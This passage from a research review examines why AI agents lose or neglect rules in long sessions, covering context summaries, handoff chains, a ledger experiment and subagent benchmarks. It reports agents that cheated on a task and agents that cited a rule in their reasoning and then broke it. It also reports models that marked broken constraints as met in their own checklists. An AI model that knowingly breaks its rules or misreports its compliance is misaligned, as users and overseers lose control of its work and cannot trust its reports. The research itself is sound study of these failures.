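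How often a summary drops a rule depends heavily on the model and the session. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long sessions and found that 17% survived on average. That average includes two crude methods that almost never kept a rule from the start of a session, one of which discards all but the last five turns. GPT-5.4 mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the kind of session.

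Stronger models also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild a program that they could run but whose code they could not see. Three rules banned copying the program, using the internet and submitting anything but an original implementation. The summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist, yet the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out 1.93. Each summary draws on the one before, so a rule missing from one summary cannot return in later ones. But some models summarise more often than others, so the mix of models may differ between the first and tenth summaries, which may account for part of the increase.

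Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Claude ran at maximum reasoning effort and the other two at medium, which may have contributed to the difference. Some agents cheated on the task, but they began cheating before the first summary, while the rules were still in context.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a summary. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the constraints on what features to build, 35.9% of those on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often work out the intended features from the code it has already written, but it can't tell from the code that the user wanted the login page left untouched. Wang and colleagues likewise found that rules about process survived least often.

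Keeping the rules in a separate list seems to work better than asking for a more careful summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy any rules from each user message into a list and attach the list to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the rules. In a test with two possible answers, one of which followed the rule, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%.

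### Models that restate a rule and break it

A test of goal neglect must keep the rule in the context. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, did this and asked models to state the rule. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs. Each brief had five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget or a minimum sample size, and a list of banned moves. Over six turns, the user pressed for changes with messages like "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component".

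After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the objective, constraints and banned moves. The answer never went back into the original conversation, so it couldn't act as a reminder. Models restated the brief with 97.3% accuracy. The main exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers often hit a length limit. It passed in every run when Kruthof raised the limit.

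The proposals were less faithful. The table shows how many runs under pressure ended with a proposal that broke or stretched at least one constraint, even though the model had just restated the brief correctly. Two judge models marked every run.

| Model | Runs, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Runs, GPT-5.4 as judge | Individual constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
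| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

The percentages for runs are high partly because a run counts if it stretches just one of about six constraints. They also depend on the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 91.1% of the runs that counted had only stretched a constraint. But human raters, who didn't know which model or condition they were marking, confirmed that pressure does harm. They found outright violations in 7.7% of single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

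Like Duncan's patients, Kruthof's models could state a requirement while failing to meet it, but the similarity is weaker than it looks. The brief was still in the conversation, so Kruthof treats the restatement as a test of whether the constraints remain legible, not of memory. The user also asked for things that were in tension with the brief. A model that adds a component and goes over budget may be resolving a conflict between instructions by giving priority to the latest request.

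Not all of the failures came from pressure. When the Claude judge graded Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite turn by turn, 42.1% of Gemini's proposals fell short in the first turn, before the user had pushed for anything. The figure rose to 78.9% in the second turn and 86.8% in the fifth.

The models had to end their proposals with a checklist of the constraints. For five of the models, Kruthof compared the checklists with the verdicts of a judge model, which had found 282 broken or stretched constraints. The checklists covered 229 of these, and the models had marked 223 as met and none as broken.

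These models may have failed to notice that they had broken a constraint, which would fit neglect. They may also have known and marked it as met anyway, or the judge may have been wrong. On the constraints that a program could check, the program and the judge agreed 96.3% of the time, but mostly because both passed nearly everything. Cohen's kappa was only 0.16, so they seldom agreed on which constraints a model had broken. Whatever the cause, a user shouldn't rely on such a checklist.

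Kruthof had the models go over the brief again after the second and fourth turns. The failure rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama and not at all for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the models had simply forgotten the brief, going over it again should have helped all of them.

Kruthof also tried ten coding briefs with three models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed in 19 of 20 single-turn runs, so its failures on code had little to do with pressure. The samples for the other two models were too small to support a conclusion. The results on research proposals may not apply to coding agents.

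### Agents that cite the rule before breaking it

An agent's reasoning before it acts is better evidence of whether it knew a rule than its apology afterwards. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined persistent agents, which keep working at an unfinished task, in realistic workplaces where the documentation contained a rule against an available shortcut. In 99.1% of 1,016 violations, one of the agent's tools had output the text of the rule, nearly always before the agent began the work itself.

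In 87 of 98 sampled violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. It most often cited the user's goal as justification. In one case, the agent used an exceptional procedure after noting that, according to the documentation, it was for "re-sending a payment the bank returned".

Most of these violations look like choices, because the agent mentioned the rule at the right moment and broke it anyway. In the other 11 cases, the agent's reasoning didn't mention the rule, which is weak evidence of neglect. A benchmark that recorded only the outcome would have scored both kinds of failure the same.

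The proportion may be very different for other rules. An agent that can't finish its job without breaking a rule has a reason to discuss that rule, but no such obstacle makes an agent stop and think when it forgets to add a comment to a function.

No published experiment seems to have asked a working agent, at the moment it breaks a rule, what its rules are. A suitable experiment would use a rule that opposes the agent's default behaviour and keep that rule in the context. Just before each step where the rule applies, the experimenter would make three copies of the session. The experimenter would let the first copy continue, ask the second to list all its rules, and ask the third which rules apply to its next step. Neither question would mention the rule being tested.

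If an agent can list the rule but doesn't name it as relevant to the next step, it has failed to recognize that the rule applies there. If it names the rule in both cases and the undisturbed copy still breaks it, the cause is harder to determine, because the question may have prompted the agent to look for something it would otherwise have missed. It would help to compare steps where the undisturbed copy follows the rule with steps where it doesn't. If agents name the rule equally often before both kinds of step, their ability to state it has little to do with whether they follow it.

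### Distance from the rule

A rule can be in the context and still have too little influence on what the model writes next. One possible reason is that models attend less to distant text. *MMMT-IF*, the 2024 test with images, is early evidence. According to Kutomanov, its conversations last up to 20 turns, and the user gradually adds up to six rules on the form of the answers, such as the number of words in a sentence. Averaged over three models, the share of rules kept fell from 0.81 in the first turn to 0.64 in the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points.

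The models could evidently follow many of the rules they had been breaking. But the repetition brought the rules closer and also gathered scattered instructions into one list, so the models didn't have to search for them. Mittal's closing reminder may have helped much less because it followed a short prompt that already had all the rules in one place.

More recently, Wang and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were more likely to keep a rule when summarizing a session if it appeared late, close to the request for a summary. Halving the session to 50,000 tokens helped rules at the beginning and in the middle but not those at the end, as one would expect if distance were the problem. The missing answer lines in the padded-context pilot also fit this explanation.

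Distance can't fully explain these failures, because Kruthof's longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window and models still departed from constraints they could restate. The inbox agent also deleted nothing until its session reached 100,000 tokens, though nobody had asked it to continue before then.

### Finding the rule at the right moment

Another possibility is that the model could look up the rule, but nothing prompts it to. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) gave a coding agent a memory tool containing four notes relevant to its task. The project's instruction files mentioned using the memory 32 times, but the agent made no memory calls in 114 turns. When the surrounding program put notes or an index of them into the context, agents used them, in one case opening all three indexed notes within seconds.

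This evidence comes from only a handful of runs, and the notes were outside the context, unlike a neglected rule. The agents also passed all the tests whether or not they used the notes, so the one that ignored them may not have needed them. But the project files contained instructions to use the memory, and the agent didn't follow them until the program gave it an occasion to.

To study whether an agent still knows the rule it breaks, researchers can examine the model's internal activity. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave models coding jobs with several sub-tasks. They found that a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text, encode which sub-task comes next. When the researchers copied this signal into a job in another programming language, the model performed the same operation there, so the signal helps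 to cause the action.

In Sen Sharma and colleagues' account, a model keeps rereading its goal from the task description, compares it with the progress so far and pursues what remains. If that is right, the model would need to reread a rule each time it applies, and missing it once could lead the model to break a rule it could state a moment later. Their experiment concerned steps of the task, which the visible progress helps the model recall. Progress would not offer the same reminder of a rule about how to do the work, because such a rule is not a step left to complete. A direct test would be to look for a similar signal for a formatting rule and check whether it is missing when the model breaks that rule.

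Finding traces of a rule's subject inside a model wouldn't establish that the model had registered what the rule requires. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) studied a model that controls a robot arm. The robot did a task in 81 of 92 attempts when told to do it, and in 76 of 92 when told not to. The words that named the task clearly influenced the robot, but the prohibition had no detectable effect. This is inability rather than goal neglect, since the model failed with a single rule and no added load, and language models handle prohibitions far better.

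### Reasoning spent on the main task

The main task may also take up the reasoning a model needs to apply its rules. Salle and colleagues suggest something similar about summaries. They propose that a model writes down what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a rule, though not correctly. Feature requests survive at a high rate, which fits that idea.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) found a possible case of goal neglect in conversation. An agent that guided people through reflection exercises strayed from its rules most where the task was most demanding, often by putting several questions into one message. But it also praised users in about a third of its turns, despite an instruction not to, and asked a challenging question in only 1.2%, although its prompt called for them. These last two failures look more like habits than effects of load.

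The reasoning in *Unfinished-Bench* counts against this explanation for the violations it covers, because the agents devoted some of their reasoning to the rule and then justified breaking it. The explanation could still hold for smaller rules about form and procedure. If it does, a model's reasoning should mention a rule less often as the task gets harder, and compliance should fall mainly in the runs where the rule goes unmentioned. Researchers could check this in existing records of agents' reasoning.

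## One agent against a chain of agents on a ledger task

Since agents tend to make more mistakes as their context fills up, a developer might divide a long job among several agents. Each agent does a few steps and writes a handoff note. The next agent starts with a fresh context that contains the note but not the history behind it. The shorter context should reduce errors, but the note may leave out something a later agent needs. Anchan and Sen built a mathematical model of this trade-off and tested it on a bookkeeping task.

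### Two costs

Suppose a job has L steps and succeeds only if every step is right. At step t, a single agent's context holds c₀ + kt tokens, where c₀ is the length of the task statement and k is the number of tokens each step adds. Let ε(c) be the chance that the agent gets a step wrong with c tokens in its context.

If steps fail independently, their chances of success multiply. Sums are easier to handle than products, so Anchan and Sen take logarithms and define the loss at each step as

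g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c))

The losses add up to a total G, and the chance of success is e^(−G). For small error rates, the loss and the error rate are nearly equal. For example, a 2% chance of failure is a loss of 0.0202.

A single agent incurs an *attention tax*, the extra loss at each step from having more text in its context than a fresh agent would. A chain of agents incurs a *handoff tax*, h, each time one agent takes over from another. The handoff tax is the loss from working from a note instead of the full history, after adjusting for the difference in length.

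If context length had no effect on errors, handoffs could only do harm. A single agent would then do at least as well as any chain, as Tran and Kiela concluded for an agent that uses its context perfectly.

### The crossover

Now suppose the loss rises in a straight line, g(c) = g₀ + λc, so that each extra token in the context adds λ. The simplest chain gives every agent one step. Each agent after the first reads the task statement, a note of s tokens and the k tokens of its own step. The single agent's attention tax at step t is therefore

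λ(c₀ + kt) − λ(c₀ + s + k) = λ[k(t − 1) − s]

Both systems do the first step under the same conditions, so only steps 2 to L matter. Over those steps, the values of t − 1 add up to L(L − 1)/2, and the chain pays the handoff tax L − 1 times. Subtracting the handoff taxes from the attention taxes gives the chain's advantage:

(L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h)

The chain is more likely to succeed when this is positive, which means when

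L > 2(h + λs)/(λk)

Costly handoffs and long notes raise this threshold. A context that grows faster, or a model that degrades faster as it grows, lowers it.

In Anchan and Sen's example, an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. They set λ at 0.000005, k at 400 tokens, s at 300 tokens and h at 0.02. Then λk is 0.002 and λs is 0.0015, so the threshold is 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5, and the chain does better than the single agent from 22 transactions onwards. They chose these values because they seemed plausible and did not measure them.

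One step per agent is usually not the best division. If each agent takes m steps, the handoff tax comes to about h/m per step. The text that each agent accumulates during its own steps costs about λkm/2 per step. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, at

m = √(2h/(λk))

In the example this is √20, or about 4.5 steps. The formula is meant for long jobs. In a short job, the best split also depends on how evenly the steps divide among the agents.

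The table shows the chance of completing the example ledger without an error, calculated from the same model with a task statement of 1,000 tokens and g₀ = 0.002.

| Transactions | One agent | One transaction per agent | Five transactions per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 52% | 52% | 68% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

The crossover at 22 applies only to one-step agents. With five transactions per agent, the chain is ahead from eight transactions onwards because it needs far fewer handoffs.

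Error rates can't rise linearly forever. If they level off, a chain of one-step agents may never catch up with a single agent, because each handoff adds more error than a fresh agent avoids on its one step. Giving each agent more steps can still help, since one handoff then reduces the error on several steps. In one of Anchan and Sen's numerical examples, a chain of one-step agents never beats the single agent, but a chain of two-step agents does on every task of 28 steps or more.

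### The ledger experiment

The real ledgers started with a balance of 50,000 and had 20, 50 or 100 transactions. Deposits, withdrawals and percentage fees need only the current balance and the new entry. Other entries depend on earlier ones. A hold sets money aside, and a release returns it three to twelve transactions later but gives only the hold's identification number. A reversal cancels an earlier deposit or withdrawal in the same way, so the agent must find the amount for a release or reversal in its context or in a handoff note. Administrative text without digits brought each entry to about 400 tokens.

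The single agent worked through a whole ledger in one growing conversation. In the chain, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next agent. The note was supposed to be about 300 tokens long and give the balance, every open hold, and the number and amount of each of the last twelve transactions. With this instruction, notes in the calibration runs averaged 183 tokens. Both systems used gpt-oss-20b, the small model from the padded-context pilot, at low reasoning effort and with at most 512 tokens of output per transaction. Both worked through the same 100 ledgers at each length.

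| Transactions | Correct final balance, single agent | Correct final balance, chain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The chain did better than the single agent at every length, although its 15-point lead at 20 transactions was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). It still failed on nine out of ten of the longest ledgers. Its agents got about 97% of transactions right, not counting fees, but the errors added up over 100 transactions.

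The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in context to 11.2% at 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 70.7% above 36,000. Factors other than length may have contributed. The agent had easier work in the shortest contexts because the first three transactions can't include a release or a reversal, though this can't explain the steep rise later on. A long context also contains more of the agent's own mistakes, and Anchan and Sen note that earlier errors can make new ones more likely. Their measurements don't separate that effect from the effect of length.

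The single agent reasoned at greater length as its context grew, and 5.1% of its calls reached the output limit, compared with 0.13% of the chain's. When Anchan and Sen kept only the ledgers on which neither system had reached the limit, the chain still led by 65% to 49% at 20 transactions and by 16% to 2% at 50. Only 12 of the longest ledgers remained, and the chain got one of them right. A larger limit might have helped the single agent, but Anchan and Sen did not try one.

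The two systems used different amounts of computation. On 20 transactions, the chain generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly because of its notes. On 100 transactions, the two generated about the same number. But the single agent reread its growing context at every step, so it processed about 2 million tokens of input per ledger, ten times as many as the chain.

### How the forecast was made

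Anchan and Sen wanted to predict the chain's success without using its results. They needed to know how errors rose with context length, which they took from the single agent's runs, and how much each handoff lowered the chance of success.

To measure that effect, the researchers had an agent process twelve transactions on each of another 100 ledgers. The agent then did the next five twice, once by continuing the conversation and once in a fresh context with only a note. The error rate excludes fees, because a fee is a percentage of the balance and is wrong whenever the balance is already wrong. It was 5.2% when the agent continued the conversation and 2.0% when it started from a note.

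The note therefore seems to have helped, but the agents with the note also had a much shorter context. The handoff tax is the difference between the improvement that the shorter context should have produced and the improvement that actually occurred:

- Over an average of 4.4 scored transactions, the total loss was about 0.235 with the full history and 0.089 with the note, an improvement of 0.146.
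- Going by the single agent's error rates at different lengths, the shorter context should have improved it by 0.172.
- The shortfall of 0.026 is the cost of working from the note.

One of the 100 notes also failed to pass on the balance correctly, which adds 0.010 and brings the handoff tax to 0.036. At that value, each handoff reduces the chance of success by about 3.5%. The tax estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the experiment doesn't establish that handoffs reduce the chance of success.

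The forecast for each ledger was then the sum of the expected losses for every scored transaction and handoff. The table compares this forecast with the share of ledgers in which the system got every scored transaction right and every note carried the balance forward unchanged.

| Transactions | Single agent, forecast | Single agent, observed | Chain, forecast | Chain, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
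| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Only the chain's columns are a real test of the forecast. The error rates by length came from the same single-agent runs as the observed results, so the close match for the single agent mainly shows that treating errors as independent was a reasonable approximation. For the chain, the forecast was within 9 percentage points of the observed result at every length. However, Anchan and Sen settled the details of the calculation after all the runs had finished, so they could not have published the forecast in advance.

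The experiment did not test the crossover. The forecast put it at 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27, but the shortest ledgers had 20. Runs with five, ten and fifteen transactions would show whether the single agent does better on short jobs. The experiment also did not vary the number of transactions per agent. The measured values imply that about 4.8 is best, close to the five already chosen, but no result shows that five works better than two or ten. Finally, the experiment used only one small model. A model whose accuracy holds up better in long contexts would have a later crossover, and might have none at any practical length.

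### What a note has to contain

The ledger is a favourable case for handoffs. No entry refers back more than twelve transactions, and each agent had instructions to pass on the last twelve along with the balance and the open holds. A note that follows those instructions contains everything the next agent needs.

Handoffs hurt performance much more when an agent doesn't yet know what matters. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested agents on 56 small text games whose workings they had to discover. One agent played eight rounds and kept its full history. In the chain, eight agents played one round each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain, and the notes failed to preserve between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history.

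Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writers could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it had been largest. The 300-character limit was a smaller obstacle, because an agent almost always won when the designer used that space to describe how the game worked. Changing agents did no harm. A chain did as well as the single agent when each new player received the complete record of earlier rounds.

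An agent working on a ledger does not have to discover anything, and a correct balance summarizes all the earlier transactions. But if the balance in a handoff note is wrong, the next agent cannot tell, so the mistake can carry over despite the fresh context.

### A million moves without an error

A chain with very many handoffs can succeed only if each handoff loses almost nothing. With the ledger's handoff tax of 0.036, a chain with 100 handoffs would succeed at most 2.7% of the time even if its agents never made a mistake, because e^(−3.6) ≈ 0.027. A chain with a million handoffs would need a tax of around one in a million or less.

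*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves, and failed beyond that.

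MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive model without separate reasoning, and had each agent make one move. The prompt contained the rules of the puzzle, a procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the position of every disk. The agent replied with its move and the resulting position, which went into the next agent's prompt. Nothing else in the history affects the right move, so this handoff loses no relevant information.

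Each move still had to be almost perfectly reliable. An agent that made one mistake per thousand moves would have practically no chance of completing a million. MAKER therefore asked for several answers to each step and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of any other. If an answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with each other, the chance that the right one wins with a required lead of v votes is

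1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v)

For p = 0.999 and v = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle would be about 99.9%. The vote covered the new position as well as the move, so it also protected against errors in the handoff.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but some steps were harder than others for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 votes. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because confused answers were often long or badly formatted. Discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

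Voting does not help on a step where a model makes the same mistake most of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the success rate to 23%. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right but was wrong more than half the time on a few. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 195 moves, but a chain of one-step agents with voting never completed it.

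Pushkin and Abbé then had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and combined the plans that started from neighbouring positions. With this method, the model solved the 13-piece puzzle in 76% of runs. A very short context can evidently leave out information that would help an agent notice a mistake, which is another reason not to assume that one step per agent is best.

### From correct balances to rules

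In the ledger experiment, Anchan and Sen scored the accuracy of the sums and did not score rule compliance separately. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that a chain of agents would be better at following standing rules (rules that apply throughout a job, such as "never edit the test files").

MAKER comes a little closer, because its agents made more than a million moves without breaking the rules of the puzzle. But every prompt repeated those rules and a procedure that led to a legal move, and a program discarded answers that did not match the output format. Applying the rules was also the agents' whole task, so they had no other work to distract them.

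Voting may be less useful for rules than it was for moves. A model that breaks a rule out of habit tends to break it in the same way each time, as o4-mini did on its hard moves. If most copies of the model add a forbidden comment, the version with the comment will win the vote.

A chain might help with rules if distance or accumulated text weakens them. Anchan and Sen fitted a curve to the padded-context pilot, where missing answer lines caused most of the rise in faulty replies. The curve starts to climb at about 27,000 tokens. They used it in their model with an assumed handoff tax of 0.02 or 0.05. One-step agents would overtake a single agent at 20 or 26 steps, respectively, if each step added 2,000 tokens, and at 103 or 131 if each added 400. They did not run such a chain, and the point where the faults begin to climb is very uncertain.

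Handoffs may also affect rule-following very differently from task performance. Salle and colleagues varied how soon coding agents had to summarise their context. GPT-5.4 did so at least 15 times per run on average at the lowest limit and no more than about twice at the highest, but its scores barely changed. Yet the summaries steadily lost the rules against cheating, which the agents could not recover from their files. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that summaries and plans often turned restrictions into mere remarks, while handing over the full state preserved every restriction.

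Even a small chance of losing a rule at each handoff adds up over a long chain. Wang and colleagues found that models summarising only 10,000 tokens kept about 90% of rules in one kind of session. If a rule has a 90% chance of surviving each handoff, and every agent that doesn't receive it breaks it, the handoff tax is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. With the other values from Anchan and Sen's example, one-step agents would overtake the single agent at 107 steps instead of 22. A 100-transaction ledger with five transactions per agent has 19 handoffs. The rule would have only a 14% chance of surviving all of them, so the chain would probably replace goal neglect with lost instructions.

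Repeating the rules to every agent avoids this loss. In the model, each new agent already reads the task statement, so any rules in it would reach the whole chain. Rules that the user adds later need to go there too, or in a separate list that the agents don't rewrite. Some rules also require a record of earlier work. An agent told to run the full test suite after every tenth change can't comply if it doesn't know how many changes its predecessors made.

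An experimenter could test all this by adding rules to the ledger task that have no effect on the balance, such as marking every withdrawal above 5,000 with the word "review". After checking the model's default behaviour, the experimenter would score the rules and the sums separately in four conditions:

- a single agent that gets the rules once, at the start
- a single agent that gets them again before every transaction
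- a chain in which every agent gets them in the task statement
- a chain in which only the first agent gets them, and the rest depend on the notes

The most important comparison is between the single agent with repeated rules and the chain with repeated rules. If the single agent followed the rules as well as the chain did, repetition would be enough to explain the chain's advantage, and a developer could get the same compliance without dividing the work.

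## Subagents compared with single agents across kinds of task

Much of the work people give to agents doesn't divide into steps as neatly as a ledger does. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with four multi-agent systems on four benchmarks. Terminal Bench 2.1 consists of hard command-line tasks, NL2Repo involves writing a complete software library from one document, Deep Research Bench II involves writing research reports, and AgentIF-OneDay covers everyday tasks from work, study and home. All the systems ran in OpenAI's Codex program, and each multi-agent system could use up to four agents.

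The four systems divide the work differently. TDAG breaks a task into parts, creates a subagent for each and revises the plan as results come in. DynTaskMAS runs independent parts in parallel. In Graph-of-Agents, agents with different roles refine one another's answers. SAIGE, the researchers' own design, starts a subagent only where it predicts that the work will divide cleanly. The table gives scores out of 100 for runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

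| System | Terminal Bench 2.1 | NL2Repo | Deep Research Bench II | AgentIF-OneDay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77.1 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 62.3 |
| TDAG | 73.1 | 51.2 | 54.2 | 66.6 |
| DynTaskMAS | 71.9 | 52.3 | 54.1 | 67.2 |
| Graph-of-Agents | 69.1 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 62.8 |
| SAIGE | 75.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 74.4 |

The single agent did best on both software benchmarks and worst on the everyday tasks. Results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro were similar, but SAIGE's lead on the everyday tasks was larger (71.8 to 53.6).

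Some of the gaps are too small to mean much. The Terminal Bench percentages are consistent with 249 attempts per system, which would mean the single agent succeeded on only five more attempts than SAIGE, though 20 more than Graph-of-Agents. SAIGE also generated more tokens on the research reports, about 25 million to the single agent's 9 million, which might explain its three-point lead. Extra computation is a poor explanation for SAIGE's 12-point lead on the everyday tasks, where it generated about 4 million tokens to the single agent's 3 million and read slightly less text.

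### Where a job can be cut

Yuan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the steps of a job depend on one another. They treat a finished run as a network and link an earlier step to a later one if the later step would go worse without the earlier result. A bridge is a link whose removal splits the network in two. Suppose an agent compares hotels in twenty searches and then writes an itinerary that needs only the name of the chosen hotel. The link that carries the name is a bridge, so a subagent could do the searches in its own context and return only the name. In a programming job, a later step may need a file, an error message and a design decision from different points in the run, and removing any one link would not separate it from all of them.

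Cutting a run at a bridge reduces rereading. If every step adds one unit of text and the agent rereads everything before the next step, a ten-step run involves 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 units of rereading. Two agents with five steps each reread 10 units apiece, and the second also rereads one unit carried over from the first at each of its five steps, for a total of 25. Yuan and colleagues prove that a cut at a bridge never increases this total. The proof doesn't cover the quality of the work. It also assumes that somebody already knows how the run will go, as the experimenters did when they divided puzzles for Duncan's participants, but a working agent has to guess where the bridges will be.

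The evidence for this account is suggestive. The everyday tasks had 2.82 bridges on average, which would divide a task into just under four pieces, and SAIGE did best with a limit of four agents. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 62.5 with a limit of two, 71.8 with four and 64.0 with six. But TDAG predicted the bridges about as accurately overall and scored only 59.9, so finding the right places to cut explains at most part of SAIGE's advantage. SAIGE made fewer false cuts, which may matter more than finding every bridge. It also lets agents look up earlier results when they need them, and its score fell to 66.2 without that feature. The researchers illustrate the claim that programming has fewer bridges with one run from Terminal Bench and one from the everyday tasks.

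A rule that applies to the whole job is hard to fit into this model. If an agent reads the rule in its first step and needs it in every later one, the first step is linked to all the others. Removing one link then never splits the network, so the job has no bridges and the model, taken literally, implies that nobody should divide it. Giving every subagent its own copy of the rule solves this, because the rule no longer has to be passed on from the first step.

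### What the everyday tasks measure

SAIGE's large lead on the everyday tasks looks relevant to goal neglect, because *AgentIF-OneDay* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark as a test of instruction following. (It is separate from *AGENTIF*, a 2025 benchmark.) In one of AgentIF-OneDay's 104 tasks, the agent plans a trip to a conference and must check the venue on the official website, compare that with another source, confirm the dates and only then propose a cheap and a fast route from New York. In another, the agent rearranges a floor plan to satisfy a list of constraints in a spreadsheet.

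A judge model marks each result against yes-or-no criteria, 767 in all. Some criteria add points, and others subtract points for serious mistakes. By the benchmark's classification, 385 criteria concern content, 244 form and 138 execution. An agent can therefore raise its score considerably by finding more correct facts, without following any more of the rules about how to do or present the work. In a test sample, the judge model disagreed with human markers on about a fifth of the criteria.

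Yuan and colleagues report only total scores for this benchmark, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from following rules better. Their analysis of failed runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests that some of it came from finishing and checking the work, because single agents more often stopped before doing so on the research and everyday tasks. An unfinished report loses points for both content and form. The researchers think the agents lost track of the remaining steps as their context grew. This could be a kind of goal neglect, but a habit of wrapping up quickly would produce the same result.

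The total score can also change while instruction following stays the same. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran one agent program with several models on the same 104 tasks. It scored 0.821 overall with GLM-5.2 and 0.743 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models scored almost the same on the instruction-following criteria, at 0.784 and 0.783, but GLM-5.2 did better on factual accuracy and logic.

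### What a summary can't add

Tran and Kiela make a general argument against dividing the work. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), they compare an agent that has the full context, C, with one that has only the messages, M, that another agent wrote from C. Whoever has C could write M and then do whatever a reader of M would have done. The best possible use of C is therefore at least as good as the best possible use of M. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality:

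I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here Y is the correct answer, and I measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an agent's rules, the consequence is that a handoff note can leave out something the user asked for but can't contain more information about the user's wishes than the full record does.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes the "best possible use" of everything in its context, a premise Tran and Kiela state openly. If the agent effectively works from a degraded version of C, the inequality doesn't determine whether that version or M is the better guide. Goal neglect violates this premise, because a neglected rule is in the context but doesn't affect the output. The information argument is therefore sound, but it can't establish whether subagents would reduce neglect. Anchan and Sen's crossover comes from dropping the same premise.

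Tran and Kiela also compared the two approaches with equal limits on reasoning tokens. Four models answered questions that require several facts, such as which river runs through a person's birthplace. In the chain, a planner divided the question into steps, agents worked on them in turn, and a last agent combined the results. In the debate, two agents answered separately and criticised each other. The table shows average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions.

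| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single agent | Chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, neither approach produced useful reasoning. Above that, the single agent stayed about four points ahead of the chain, while the debate nearly caught up with the single agent when the limit was large. The single agent typically used far fewer tokens than its limit allowed.

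In some of its mistakes, the chain seems to have lost track of a requirement. On the harder set of questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 questions and only the chain was right on 72. On those 124, the chain considered more people and places but drifted from the conditions in the question. In 23 of them, its reasoning contained the right answer but its final reply didn't.

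Tran and Kiela tested their premise by damaging the context. The chain overtook the single agent when they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Added text resembles an agent's session much more than random words do, though hours of tool output would be a far heavier burden. The questions also had short factual answers and no rules about how to work, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about rule-following.

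### The investor task

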